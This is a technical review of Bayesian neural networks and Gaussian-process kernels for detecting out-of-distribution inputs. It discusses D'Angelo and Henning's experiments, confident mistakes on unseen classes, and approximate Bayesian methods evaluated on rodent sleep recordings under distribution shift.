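### Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes

Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ neurons, whose output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs $h_j(x)$:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,h_j(x)$$

If the bias $b$ has a Gaussian prior and each output weight $v_j$ has an independent prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/H$, the sum for a fixed input approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. This follows from the central limit theorem, because the sum has many small independent random terms. Dividing the variance by $H$ stops the sum from growing without limit. Neal proved the Gaussian limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s, as *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) recounts, and later researchers extended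 it to deep networks.

The same argument applies to any finite set of inputs, so their outputs are jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and it describes the process completely if the mean is zero. The activation function and the prior on the weights determine the kernel.

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior has a closed form. The variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

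$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,k_*$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and $k_*$ holds those between $x_*$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount that the data remove. The training labels don't appear in the formula. Once the kernel and the noise are fixed, the epistemic uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie.

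### One training point under two kernels

The RBF kernel (radial basis function) makes the covariance depend only on distance:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Bigr)$$

Suppose that there is one training point, at $x=3$, with $\ell=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.02$. The posterior variance is then

$$\sigma^2(x_*)=1-\frac{e^{-(x_*-3)^2}}{1.02}$$

The variance is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at a distance of 2, and almost 1, its prior value, at a distance of 3. Each additional training point lowers the variance nearby. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common an input is by placing a small bump on every training example. The uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the data, which is what a detector needs.

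The prediction also returns to its prior value. If the label at $x=3$ was 1, the model predicts 0.98 there, 0.13 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

The kernel of a wide ReLU network behaves differently. With one hidden layer, one input and all variance parameters set to 1, it is

$$k(x,x')=1+\frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\bigl(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr),\qquad q=1+x^2,\quad \cos\theta=\frac{1+xx'}{\sqrt{qq'}}$$

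where $q'=1+x'^2$. The prior variance is $1.5+x^2/2$, so even before training the network is less certain about large inputs than small ones. The table shows what the same training point does under each kernel.

| Test input | Distance from data | RBF variance after training | ReLU variance before training | ReLU variance after training | Share removed (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 0.02 | 99.7% |
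| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 19.50 | 1.17 | 94% |
| −3 | 6 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 5.79 | 4% |
| 9 | 6 | 1.00 | 42.00 | 4.55 | 89% |

The inputs −3 and 9 are equally far from the only training point, at 3, but observing that point removes 4% of the variance at −3 and 89% at 9. Most of the ReLU neurons that are active at 3 are still active at 9, so each sampled function continues in a nearly straight line, and fixing its value at 3 greatly narrows its likely values at 9. At −3, other neurons are active. The uncertainty therefore depends on how ReLU functions extrapolate as well as on the density of the data. A detector that flagged every variance above 1 would flag the input 6 but not the input 0, although both are three units from the training point.

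### Two clusters and two rings

D'Angelo and Henning looked for the same difference in two dimensions. They drew 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2), treated the task as regression and mapped the standard deviation of the posterior across the plane. Networks with different depths and activation functions all fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

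Under the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide network with cosine activations gave almost the same map, because its kernel is nearly an RBF kernel. The two-layer ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the clusters. The uncertainty of a network built from bump-shaped units did follow the clusters, but it fell towards the edges of the map, where the network has few units.

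They then checked finite-width networks with HMC, using five parallel chains and keeping 1,000 samples. Even at moderate widths, the maps resembled those of the infinite networks. The result also held when they turned the task into classification, where the sampled ReLU networks agreed with each other in regions without training points.

A harder dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain in the centre and in the gap between the rings. Only the RBF kernel and the network of bumps were uncertain in both places.

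The prior on the weights also affects uncertainty away from the data. One network on a one-dimensional task fitted the data whether or not its prior variance was scaled by the layer's width, but the two versions gave very different uncertainty away from the data.

These experiments refute the claim that exact inference guarantees good detection. They provide less evidence about how often detection fails in practice, because the problems are very small and most of the results are judged by eye. An earlier workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), acknowledges that its evidence is limited to low-dimensional problems.

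### The RBF kernel's advantage disappears on images

An image test in the longer paper weakens the case for the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to tell apart two MNIST digits, then used the models' uncertainty to detect the other eight digits, or pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The table shows averages over five pairs of digits.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
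|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell=1$ | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $\ell=5$ | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $\ell=10$ | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel, which looked unsuitable on the plane, detects clothing better than any of the RBF kernels and detects other digits about as well as they do. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are. With a small $\ell$, the RBF model is uncertain about ordinary test digits because no training image is close enough. With a large $\ell$, the region of low uncertainty includes unfamiliar images. No value of $\ell$ avoids both errors for this training set, because some unfamiliar images are closer to the training digits than some test digits are.

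Good AUROC scores can also hide cases where a model is certain about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of image space for the points where the ReLU network was most certain, and these points barely looked like digits. They propose checking whether the inputs a model is certain about resemble its training data as a general test, because a benchmark can cover only a few of the endless kinds of unfamiliar input.

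### Two hypotheses

Bayesian inference alone can't guarantee that a model will detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that a model class contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and that $g$ generated the data. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on $g$. No other plausible function gives a different prediction, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including in regions without data.

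For example, let $g(x)=x$ and $h(x)=x+1$, with noise of variance 1 and equal prior probabilities. Each observation adds 1/2 on average to the log odds in favour of $g$, so 20 observations typically give odds of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000 to 1. The variance between the two predictions is the product of their posterior probabilities, about 0.00005, both at $x=1{,}000$ and in the middle of the data.

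D'Angelo and Henning accept that neural networks can represent vastly more than two functions, which could leave many candidates after training, but they doubt that this flexibility alone makes networks good detectors. In the two-function case, the training data determine the function completely. The unused pixels in MNIST are the opposite extreme, since no number of training images makes the sampled networks agree about them. Whether uncertainty remains outside the data therefore depends on how far the prior lets the data narrow down the possible functions.

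Some evidence shows the same effect in practice. Li and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian and found that epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detection as the training set grew. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure, because otherwise its disappearance would imply that unfamiliar inputs no longer existed. Raina and Schmah (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* that Bayesian detection scores beat the corresponding non-Bayesian ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images or fewer. That fits the idea that Bayesian detection helps most when data are scarce, but a fair test would compare the same scores on small and large training sets.

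### Prior knowledge against uncertainty

D'Angelo and Henning go on to argue that good generalisation and good detection can conflict. Their example is a sine wave, observed at 35 points over about two periods. One model uses the RBF kernel. The other uses a periodic kernel, which builds in the knowledge that the function repeats:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2\sin^2\bigl((x-x')/2\bigr)}{\ell^2}\Bigr)$$

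The periodic model predicted held-out data better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 compared with 0.029. It also gave the training data a higher marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which statisticians often use to choose between models. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the observed range. With a single training point and the noise from the earlier example, its variance is 0.02 both at that point and exactly one thousand periods away, where the RBF model's variance would be 1.

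The general argument uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which give an upper limit on a model's expected error on new data from the same distribution. The bound increases with the error on the training data and with the distance between the posterior and the prior. A prior restricted to the right kind of function keeps that distance small but also excludes the alternatives that would have disagreed far from the data.

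Whether the periodic model has failed is debatable. If the wave continues beyond the data, the model's confident predictions are correct, and flagging those inputs would only waste a reviewer's time. If the wave stops at the edge of the data, the model is confidently wrong. D'Angelo and Henning would want the inputs flagged in both cases, because they count an input as OOD if it is improbable under the training distribution. For someone who wants to flag only inputs that the model will get wrong, prior knowledge is a problem only when it is false.

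*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found a related pattern in small regression networks tested on regions of the input space absent from their training data. HMC with ReLU activations was the more robust choice for accuracy, but HMC's uncertainty estimates got worse as the networks became wider. An activation function that improves predictions on unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily produce uncertainty estimates that mark those inputs as unfamiliar.

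### Do ensembles escape the trade-off?

Izmailov and colleagues report that deep ensembles beat a MAP solution on both detection and accuracy under shift, which suggests that the trade-off between the two isn't strict. This doesn't contradict the sine-wave argument, because that argument compares two priors. An ensemble keeps the single network's architecture and weight decay and changes only how many solutions it averages.

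In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) studied ten kinds of ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet to find where ensembles' gains come from. They confirmed that the members disagree more on shifted images, but the disagreement was almost identical on familiar and shifted images for which the average member was equally unsure. A larger single network could match the ensembles' gains. As with single networks, the ensembles' accuracy and calibration on shifted images followed from their performance on familiar ones. Improving a model overall can therefore improve both its accuracy and its uncertainty estimates.

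*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about detection on ImageNet. Ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than single networks. Each member is itself a detector, and averaging helps because the members make different detection errors, not because they disagree more about unfamiliar images. This weakens the original case for Bayesian detection, which relied on disagreement. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) also weakens that case. It proposes three new measures of disagreement for BNNs trained with variational inference, which improved on mutual information, the usual measure, but only matched total uncertainty.

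Ensembles aren't always better at detection either. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports false-positive rates at a true-positive rate of 95%. Ensembles had lower rates than the MAP solution for networks trained on MNIST (23.0% against 28.2%) and house numbers (11.3% against 17.8%), but a higher rate for CIFAR-10 (51.0% against 38.9%) and a slightly higher one for CIFAR-100.

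A more direct conflict arises when a model is trained to be uncertain about outliers. *The Best of Both Worlds* proves a lower bound on a classifier's loss on corrupted images. The bound rises as predictions on unfamiliar images approach equal probabilities for all classes, unless the network can treat corrupted and unfamiliar images very differently. The paper therefore reports unfamiliarity separately from doubt about the label. Its network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give an average prediction of 90% to 10%, but the second distribution is much more spread out. Training on outlier images increases this spread while holding the average prediction's entropy steady.

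On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false-positive rate from 42% for an ordinary network to 6% without lowering accuracy on noisy images. The conflict therefore arises in detectors that can signal unfamiliarity only by lowering their confidence in a label. However, the method needs a collection of outlier images for training, which an ordinary BNN does not.

### Priors and layers designed for detection

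If ordinary activation functions give the wrong kind of uncertainty, one can choose others. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, used activations such as $\sqrt2\sin(wx+b)$, with $b$ spread uniformly over a full period. Averaging over $b$ leaves

$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\cos\bigl(w(x-x')\bigr)\bigr]$$

which depends only on the difference between the inputs. If $w$ has a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\ell^2$, this is exactly the RBF kernel. Although each neuron is periodic, the neurons have different frequencies, so together they don't repeat. In their experiments, these networks performed about as well as ordinary ones on familiar data and detected unfamiliar inputs robustly. But like the RBF model, they return to the prior away from the data, so they give up whatever a ReLU network would have extrapolated correctly.

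A function-space prior can also make a network imitate a chosen Gaussian process, but only on inputs specified in advance. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) confirms that such priors can lose the desired behaviour outside the range of the training inputs, and finds that periodic activations reduce the problem.

Kristiadi and colleagues instead keep the ReLU network and add the missing uncertainty at its output. Far from the data, the mean and standard deviation of a ReLU network's output both grow in proportion to the distance $\alpha$, so their ratio, which determines the confidence, approaches a constant. For example, in a two-class problem with mean $2\alpha$ and variance $\alpha^2$, the usual approximation gives a confidence that levels off at about 96%. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020)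 had shown that uncertainty in the last layer alone is enough to keep this limit below 100%, but the limit can still be far too high.

Their remedy adds a Gaussian process that represents infinitely many extra ReLU units spread across the input space. It contributes almost nothing near the data, but its variance grows with the cube of the distance. If the variance in the example were $\alpha^3$, confidence would fall to 73% at $\alpha=10$ and 58% at $\alpha=100$, and would approach 50% as $\alpha$ grew further. The table shows how detection changed when they added the process to a network with uncertainty only in its last layer and tuned it using images of synthetic noise.

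| Trained on | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8% | 24.2% |
| House numbers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 63.0% |

The added process has mean zero and acts after the last layer, so the network's average output stays the same. A model can therefore become much less certain about unfamiliar inputs without making worse predictions on shifted ones. Calibration on familiar images became slightly worse, because some outliers lie close to the training data and the method can't raise uncertainty on those outliers without affecting the familiar images near them.

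Park and Blei (2023), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, build the link to data density into every layer. They start from Bayesian linear regression, where the uncertainty already grows as an input becomes less probable under a Gaussian fitted to the training inputs. Their layers add random noise to each hidden unit with a variance that includes the term

$$\gamma\cdot\tfrac12\,h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$$

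where $h$ is the layer's input, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of such inputs in training and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave more reliable uncertainty and more robust detection than the existing methods they compared.

In a linear model, the same rule gives the weights a covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, whereas the EmpCov prior, designed to protect accuracy, makes it nearly proportional to $\Sigma$. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. Park and Blei's rule makes the weights' variance 100 times larger along the second direction, so any movement along it signals an unfamiliar input. EmpCov makes it about 100 times smaller, so such movement has little effect on the prediction. In a deep network, however, the extra noise could also change the label, as random weights on unused pixels do. Kristiadi and colleagues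 avoid that risk by adding the uncertainty after the last layer.

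## Confident mistakes on unseen classes

A network can be built to become less certain far from its training data, but an image of a new class may be close to that data. Dogs look much like cats, so a network trained on cats but not dogs may label a dog "cat" with high confidence. In a position paper, Li and colleagues argue that better uncertainty estimates can't reliably prevent this. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, while a detector has to determine where the input came from.

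### What the detectors measure

Most detectors built on a classifier use either its output or its features, the signals in its last hidden layer. An uncertainty-based detector uses the output. It might flag an image whose highest class probability is low, which happens when no known label fits clearly better than the others. A feature-based detector flags an image whose features lie far from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method, for example, gives an image the score

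$$s(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $e(x)$ is the image's features, $\mu_c$ is the average of the features over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance.

The operator wants the probability that the image came from another distribution. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs do, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{ood}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{ood}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

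For a fixed $\pi$, this depends on the image only through the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which neither kind of score estimates. A network trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks can confidently assign a dog to one of those classes and compute features for it that look like those of the training images, even though the training distribution contains no dogs.

### Dogs that pass for cats and trucks

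Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of the test images correctly. They used the Mahalanobis method to pick out photographs of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Training had required the network to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, which it could do without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

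A network can confidently mislabel a new class even when that class doesn't look like a known one. A smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it labelled real trucks. Presumably the dogs had some feature that the network used to tell trucks from automobiles.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger networks on three collections of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. Detectors that used the highest class probability still accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images. Guessing would give 95%, so confidence was informative. On photographs of striped surfaces, detectors that used the network's output did about as well as guessing.

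In a language test, a model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its miss rate on unfamiliar sentences from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, was about 95%, no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence of a dangerous failure, because SNLI uses the same three labels. The shift is a covariate shift, so the model's confident answers could well be right.

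### Familiar images with unclear labels

The opposite error is to flag a familiar image because its label is unclear. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have their own class, such as a keyboard on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and confirmed that networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. When they mixed these images with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, uncertainty-based detectors separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

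Errors in the training labels can cause a similar overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to familiar images that the network misclassifies with low confidence. Their scores overlap with those of unfamiliar images, so a detector can't tell the two apart. Flagging these familiar images is a mistake if the goal is to detect new classes, but it is useful if the goal is to catch wrong answers.

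### Irreducible error

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from the features themselves by training a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, on the features of four ImageNet networks. They trained it on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information no real detector would have, and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. If the oracle's AUROC is $A$, they treat $1-A$ as irreducible error, because the features lack the information needed to separate these images and no other way of measuring distance between features can recover it. On difficult collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two kinds of image.

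A second part of the error comes from features that don't help detect unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis method uses every direction in feature space, although only a few may distinguish a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the method's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

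The irreducible error is irreducible only for a given network, since different training could produce better features. Calling it irreducible also assumes that a linear classifier extracts everything useful from the network's features. That seems reasonable, because when Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors to the features of 11 ImageNet networks, replacing a linear detector with a small neural network raised the AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991.

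Lee and Kang found a more serious problem with such oracles, which is that they learn to recognise one collection of images rather than unfamiliarity in general. They compared a linear detector fitted to images from the collection it would be tested on with one fitted only to other collections. They also tested a score that needs no unfamiliar images.

| Familiar images | Fitted to the same collection | Fitted to other collections | No unfamiliar images used |
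|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting a detector to other unfamiliar images was worse than using none. Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift in average features from the familiar images to collection $t$, measured relative to the features' normal variation. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average shift for the other collections. A linear detector fitted to the other collections then loses

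$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

of its separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. With the full set of features from an ImageNet network, the cosine was about 0.49 on average, so roughly half of the separation would disappear.

Much of the oracle's lead over ordinary detectors therefore can't be matched by a detector built before the unfamiliar images are known. The case for irreducible error still holds, because the oracle made mistakes even with access to those images. The minimum error rate for a usable detector is probably higher than the oracle's.

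### What exact Bayesian inference can and cannot fix

For a classifier, the likelihood of the training data is a product of label probabilities:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

The formula for the posterior doesn't include the density of the images, $p(x)$. The exact posterior therefore shows which ways of labelling images remain plausible after training, but it contains no estimate of how common an image is, and sampling the posterior more accurately can't add one.

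Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps with one of the two errors. If a familiar photograph shows both a desk and a keyboard, and every sampled network gives the two labels equal probability, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. A detector that uses only epistemic uncertainty then correctly avoids flagging the photograph as unfamiliar.

A Bayesian neural network can confidently classify a dog as a cat if its training data contained no dogs. If every sampled network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, total uncertainty is low and epistemic uncertainty is zero. The networks would disagree only if some of them relied on a cue that makes a dog look more like a truck or an airplane. If all the cues that identify cats also fit dogs, the networks will agree even with perfect sampling from the posterior. Poor sampling might even detect the dog better, by adding disagreement that the true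 posterior doesn't contain.

In a full BNN, weights on unused pixels keep their prior distribution however many training images are added, so Li and colleagues go too far in arguing that epistemic uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulate. Their experiment with growing training sets could not show this leftover uncertainty, because only the network's last layer was uncertain. But it helps only if the new images vary in directions that the training images didn't cover, and photographs of dogs probably vary in much the same directions as photographs of cats.

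The same objection applies to deep ensembles, which Li and colleagues treat as an approximation to the Bayesian average. Adding members improves the estimate of how much trained networks disagree about the label, but the networks can still agree on a label for an input from a new class.

### Outlier images, an extra class and larger models

Training on outlier images gives a classifier some information about what lies outside its classes, but the benefit depends on the outliers used. Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with outlier photographs, but this did not improve its detection of MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs.

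Adding a class for "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Larger models help, but performance improves slowly with size. The largest that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million images, still had an irreducible error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Across 54 models, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally detected unfamiliar images better. Some of the best results occurred because the models had already trained on the supposedly new classes in ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

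Another approach is to model the density of the training images and flag improbable ones. This concerns the images rather than their labels, but it gives only the denominator of the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$. In an example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags the largest values and reaches 0.921. The wrong model scores higher because the unfamiliar data lie to the right, which nobody could learn from the familiar data alone.

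### How useful an imperfect score can be

Detectors based on label uncertainty can still be useful if that uncertainty is usually higher on unfamiliar inputs. Doctors likewise take a patient's temperature to look for infection, although a fever isn't itself an infection.

It works well on many benchmarks, as do feature distances. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. The table shows the best result for each collection. The miss rate is again measured at a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images.

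| Unfamiliar images | Best AUROC | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 0.962 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.842 | 65.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator couldn't pick the best detector for each collection in advance. EVA02-L's training data also included ImageNet-21k, so its ImageNet-OOD result may be a poor guide to performance on classes it has never seen.

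The last row shows how much harder detection can be. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a small fish called a Denison barb, but ImageNet labels it "electric ray". People had already mislabelled these images, so they are probably harder to detect than images from most new classes an operator would meet.

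Even so, a weak detector can be useful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images belong to new classes. At the threshold in the table, a detector flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar images. If the new images are like those in ImageNet-OOD, it also flags 81 of them, so 14% of the flagged images are unfamiliar, compared with 1% of all images. If they are like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, it flags 35, and the share is about 7%. Reviewing flagged images is therefore much more efficient than reviewing random ones, but in the second case the operator would miss 65 of the 100 new images.

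In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) independently measured a similar gap while auditing a different kind of detector. A classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples usually outperformed detectors trained only on familiar ones, but often by a small margin. The gap was 0.001 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most new classes that resembled known ones. The largest gap was 0.29, for a newsgroup about Mac hardware.

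Balachandran also found that a flawed benchmark can make a detector appear to fail. One detector scored 0.326 on office memos, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar memos were a class in its training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

The relationship between detecting unfamiliar inputs and identifying a model's mistakes also varies by task. Paplhám and colleagues found only a weak relationship between detecting unfamiliar images and identifying avoidable errors on CIFAR-10, but a stronger one on photographs of faces labelled by age. On the face photographs, the two rankings of methods had correlations of 0.64 for similar unfamiliar images and 0.47 for very different ones. An operator would need to check the relationship on their own task.

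### What Li and colleagues recommend

Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want a model to cope with changed inputs or to flag them. They would often prefer a model that still gives the right answer on noisy images or scans from another hospital. Image networks are designed to give the same prediction when such details change, so their predictions are a poor signal of the change.

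For new classes, they recommend broad pretraining. They recommend adding an "anything else" class only when its examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive. They consider such examples unrealistic to collect for tasks such as driving, where each unexpected input is different. In the longer term, they want methods that try to directly estimate $P(\text{ood}\mid x)$, the probability that an input is out of distribution.

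Rozumnyi and colleagues found that unfamiliar classes are much easier to detect when their names are known. They tested eight models that match images to text and can therefore compare an image with the names of additional classes. With only ImageNet's class names, the average miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 78%. Adding a language model's list of close relatives of each class reduced it to 59%, and adding the correct names of the unfamiliar classes reduced it to 14%. The models' features already contained most of the information needed to detect these classes, but an operator who doesn't know which new classes will appear can't supply their names.

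## Sleep recordings from other laboratories: approximate methods on natural shifts

In many applications, the inputs come from a new source but belong to the same classes as before. A laboratory that studies sleep in mice may change its equipment, place its electrodes elsewhere or switch to rats. The animals are still either awake, in REM sleep or in non-REM sleep. Several such changes often happen together, and the new data look little like a blurred or noisy copy of the old data.

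Practical Bayesian methods have done fairly well under shifts of this kind. The broadest recent test is *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine approximations to the Bayesian model average (BMA) on recordings from rodents.

### The recordings and the networks

The training data were 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice from the drug company Lundbeck. Each recording has three signals: electrical activity at the brain's surface, activity deeper in the brain, and muscle activity. A network receives 35 consecutive four-second windows and labels each one as wake, REM or non-REM. The training set has about 3.5 million labelled windows. Another 36 recordings were used to choose settings, and 36 more to test the networks on familiar data. No animal appears in more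 than one set.

Five other cohorts supplied the shifted data.

| Cohort | Recordings | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| NT1 | 28 | Mice with narcolepsy |
| A | 4 | Laboratory |
| D | 6 | Laboratory |
| B | 4 | Laboratory and genotype |
| C | 8 | Laboratory and species (rats) |

Cohorts A to D also have a second surface signal in place of the deep one, so one of the network's three inputs is a different kind of measurement. Sleep researchers have no universal rules for scoring rodents, so the same window might get a different label in another laboratory, and the shift is not purely a covariate shift. Two people labelled each of these recordings independently, and Sørensen and colleagues evaluated the networks against each person's labels separately and averaged the results.

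They used two networks. U-Sleep is a convolutional network for human sleep that they shortened to suit four-second windows. CNN-GRU passes the output of convolutional layers to a recurrent layer, which carries information from one window to the next. Both are small, with roughly 0.9 and 1.3 million weights.

### Averaging around one solution and across several

Most of the nine methods start from a trained network, the MAP solution, and add some spread around it. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) continues training and saves the weights at regular intervals, here $G=200$ times. It then averages the saved weights into a single network:

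$$\theta_{\text{SWA}}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\theta_g$$

SWAG, which came up earlier as a method that resists corruption, also uses the spread of the saved weights. It draws networks from a Gaussian centred on the SWA solution,

$$\theta\sim\mathcal N\Bigl(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac12\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

and averages their predictions. $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds each weight's own variance, and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ captures the main ways in which the weights moved together. If a weight passed through 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, SWA would set it to 1.05, and SWAG would draw it from a Gaussian around 1.05 about as wide as the spread of those four values.

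MultiSWA and MultiSWAG repeat the procedure from ten separately trained networks and average the resulting predictions. MultiSWAG draws 30 samples around each, so one prediction uses 300 networks. A deep ensemble uses the ten trained networks as they are.

The last-layer Laplace approximation needs much less computation. It fixes every weight below the last layer at its MAP value and gives the last-layer weights a Gaussian distribution. The covariance of this Gaussian is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at the MAP solution. If the peak is sharply curved, the data determine those weights closely, so the Gaussian is narrow.

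The comparison also included SGLD, mean-field variational inference and variational gradient descent, which trains a network to tolerate random noise of a fixed size on its weights.

### Smaller losses on shifted recordings

The main score was macro F1. For each sleep stage, F1 combines the share of the network's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the three stages, so a rare stage counts as much as a common one. The table gives macro F1 as a percentage, and the shifted columns are averages over the five cohorts.

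| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| SWA | 91.5 | 78.0 | 91.7 | 77.2 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | 91.9 | 77.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

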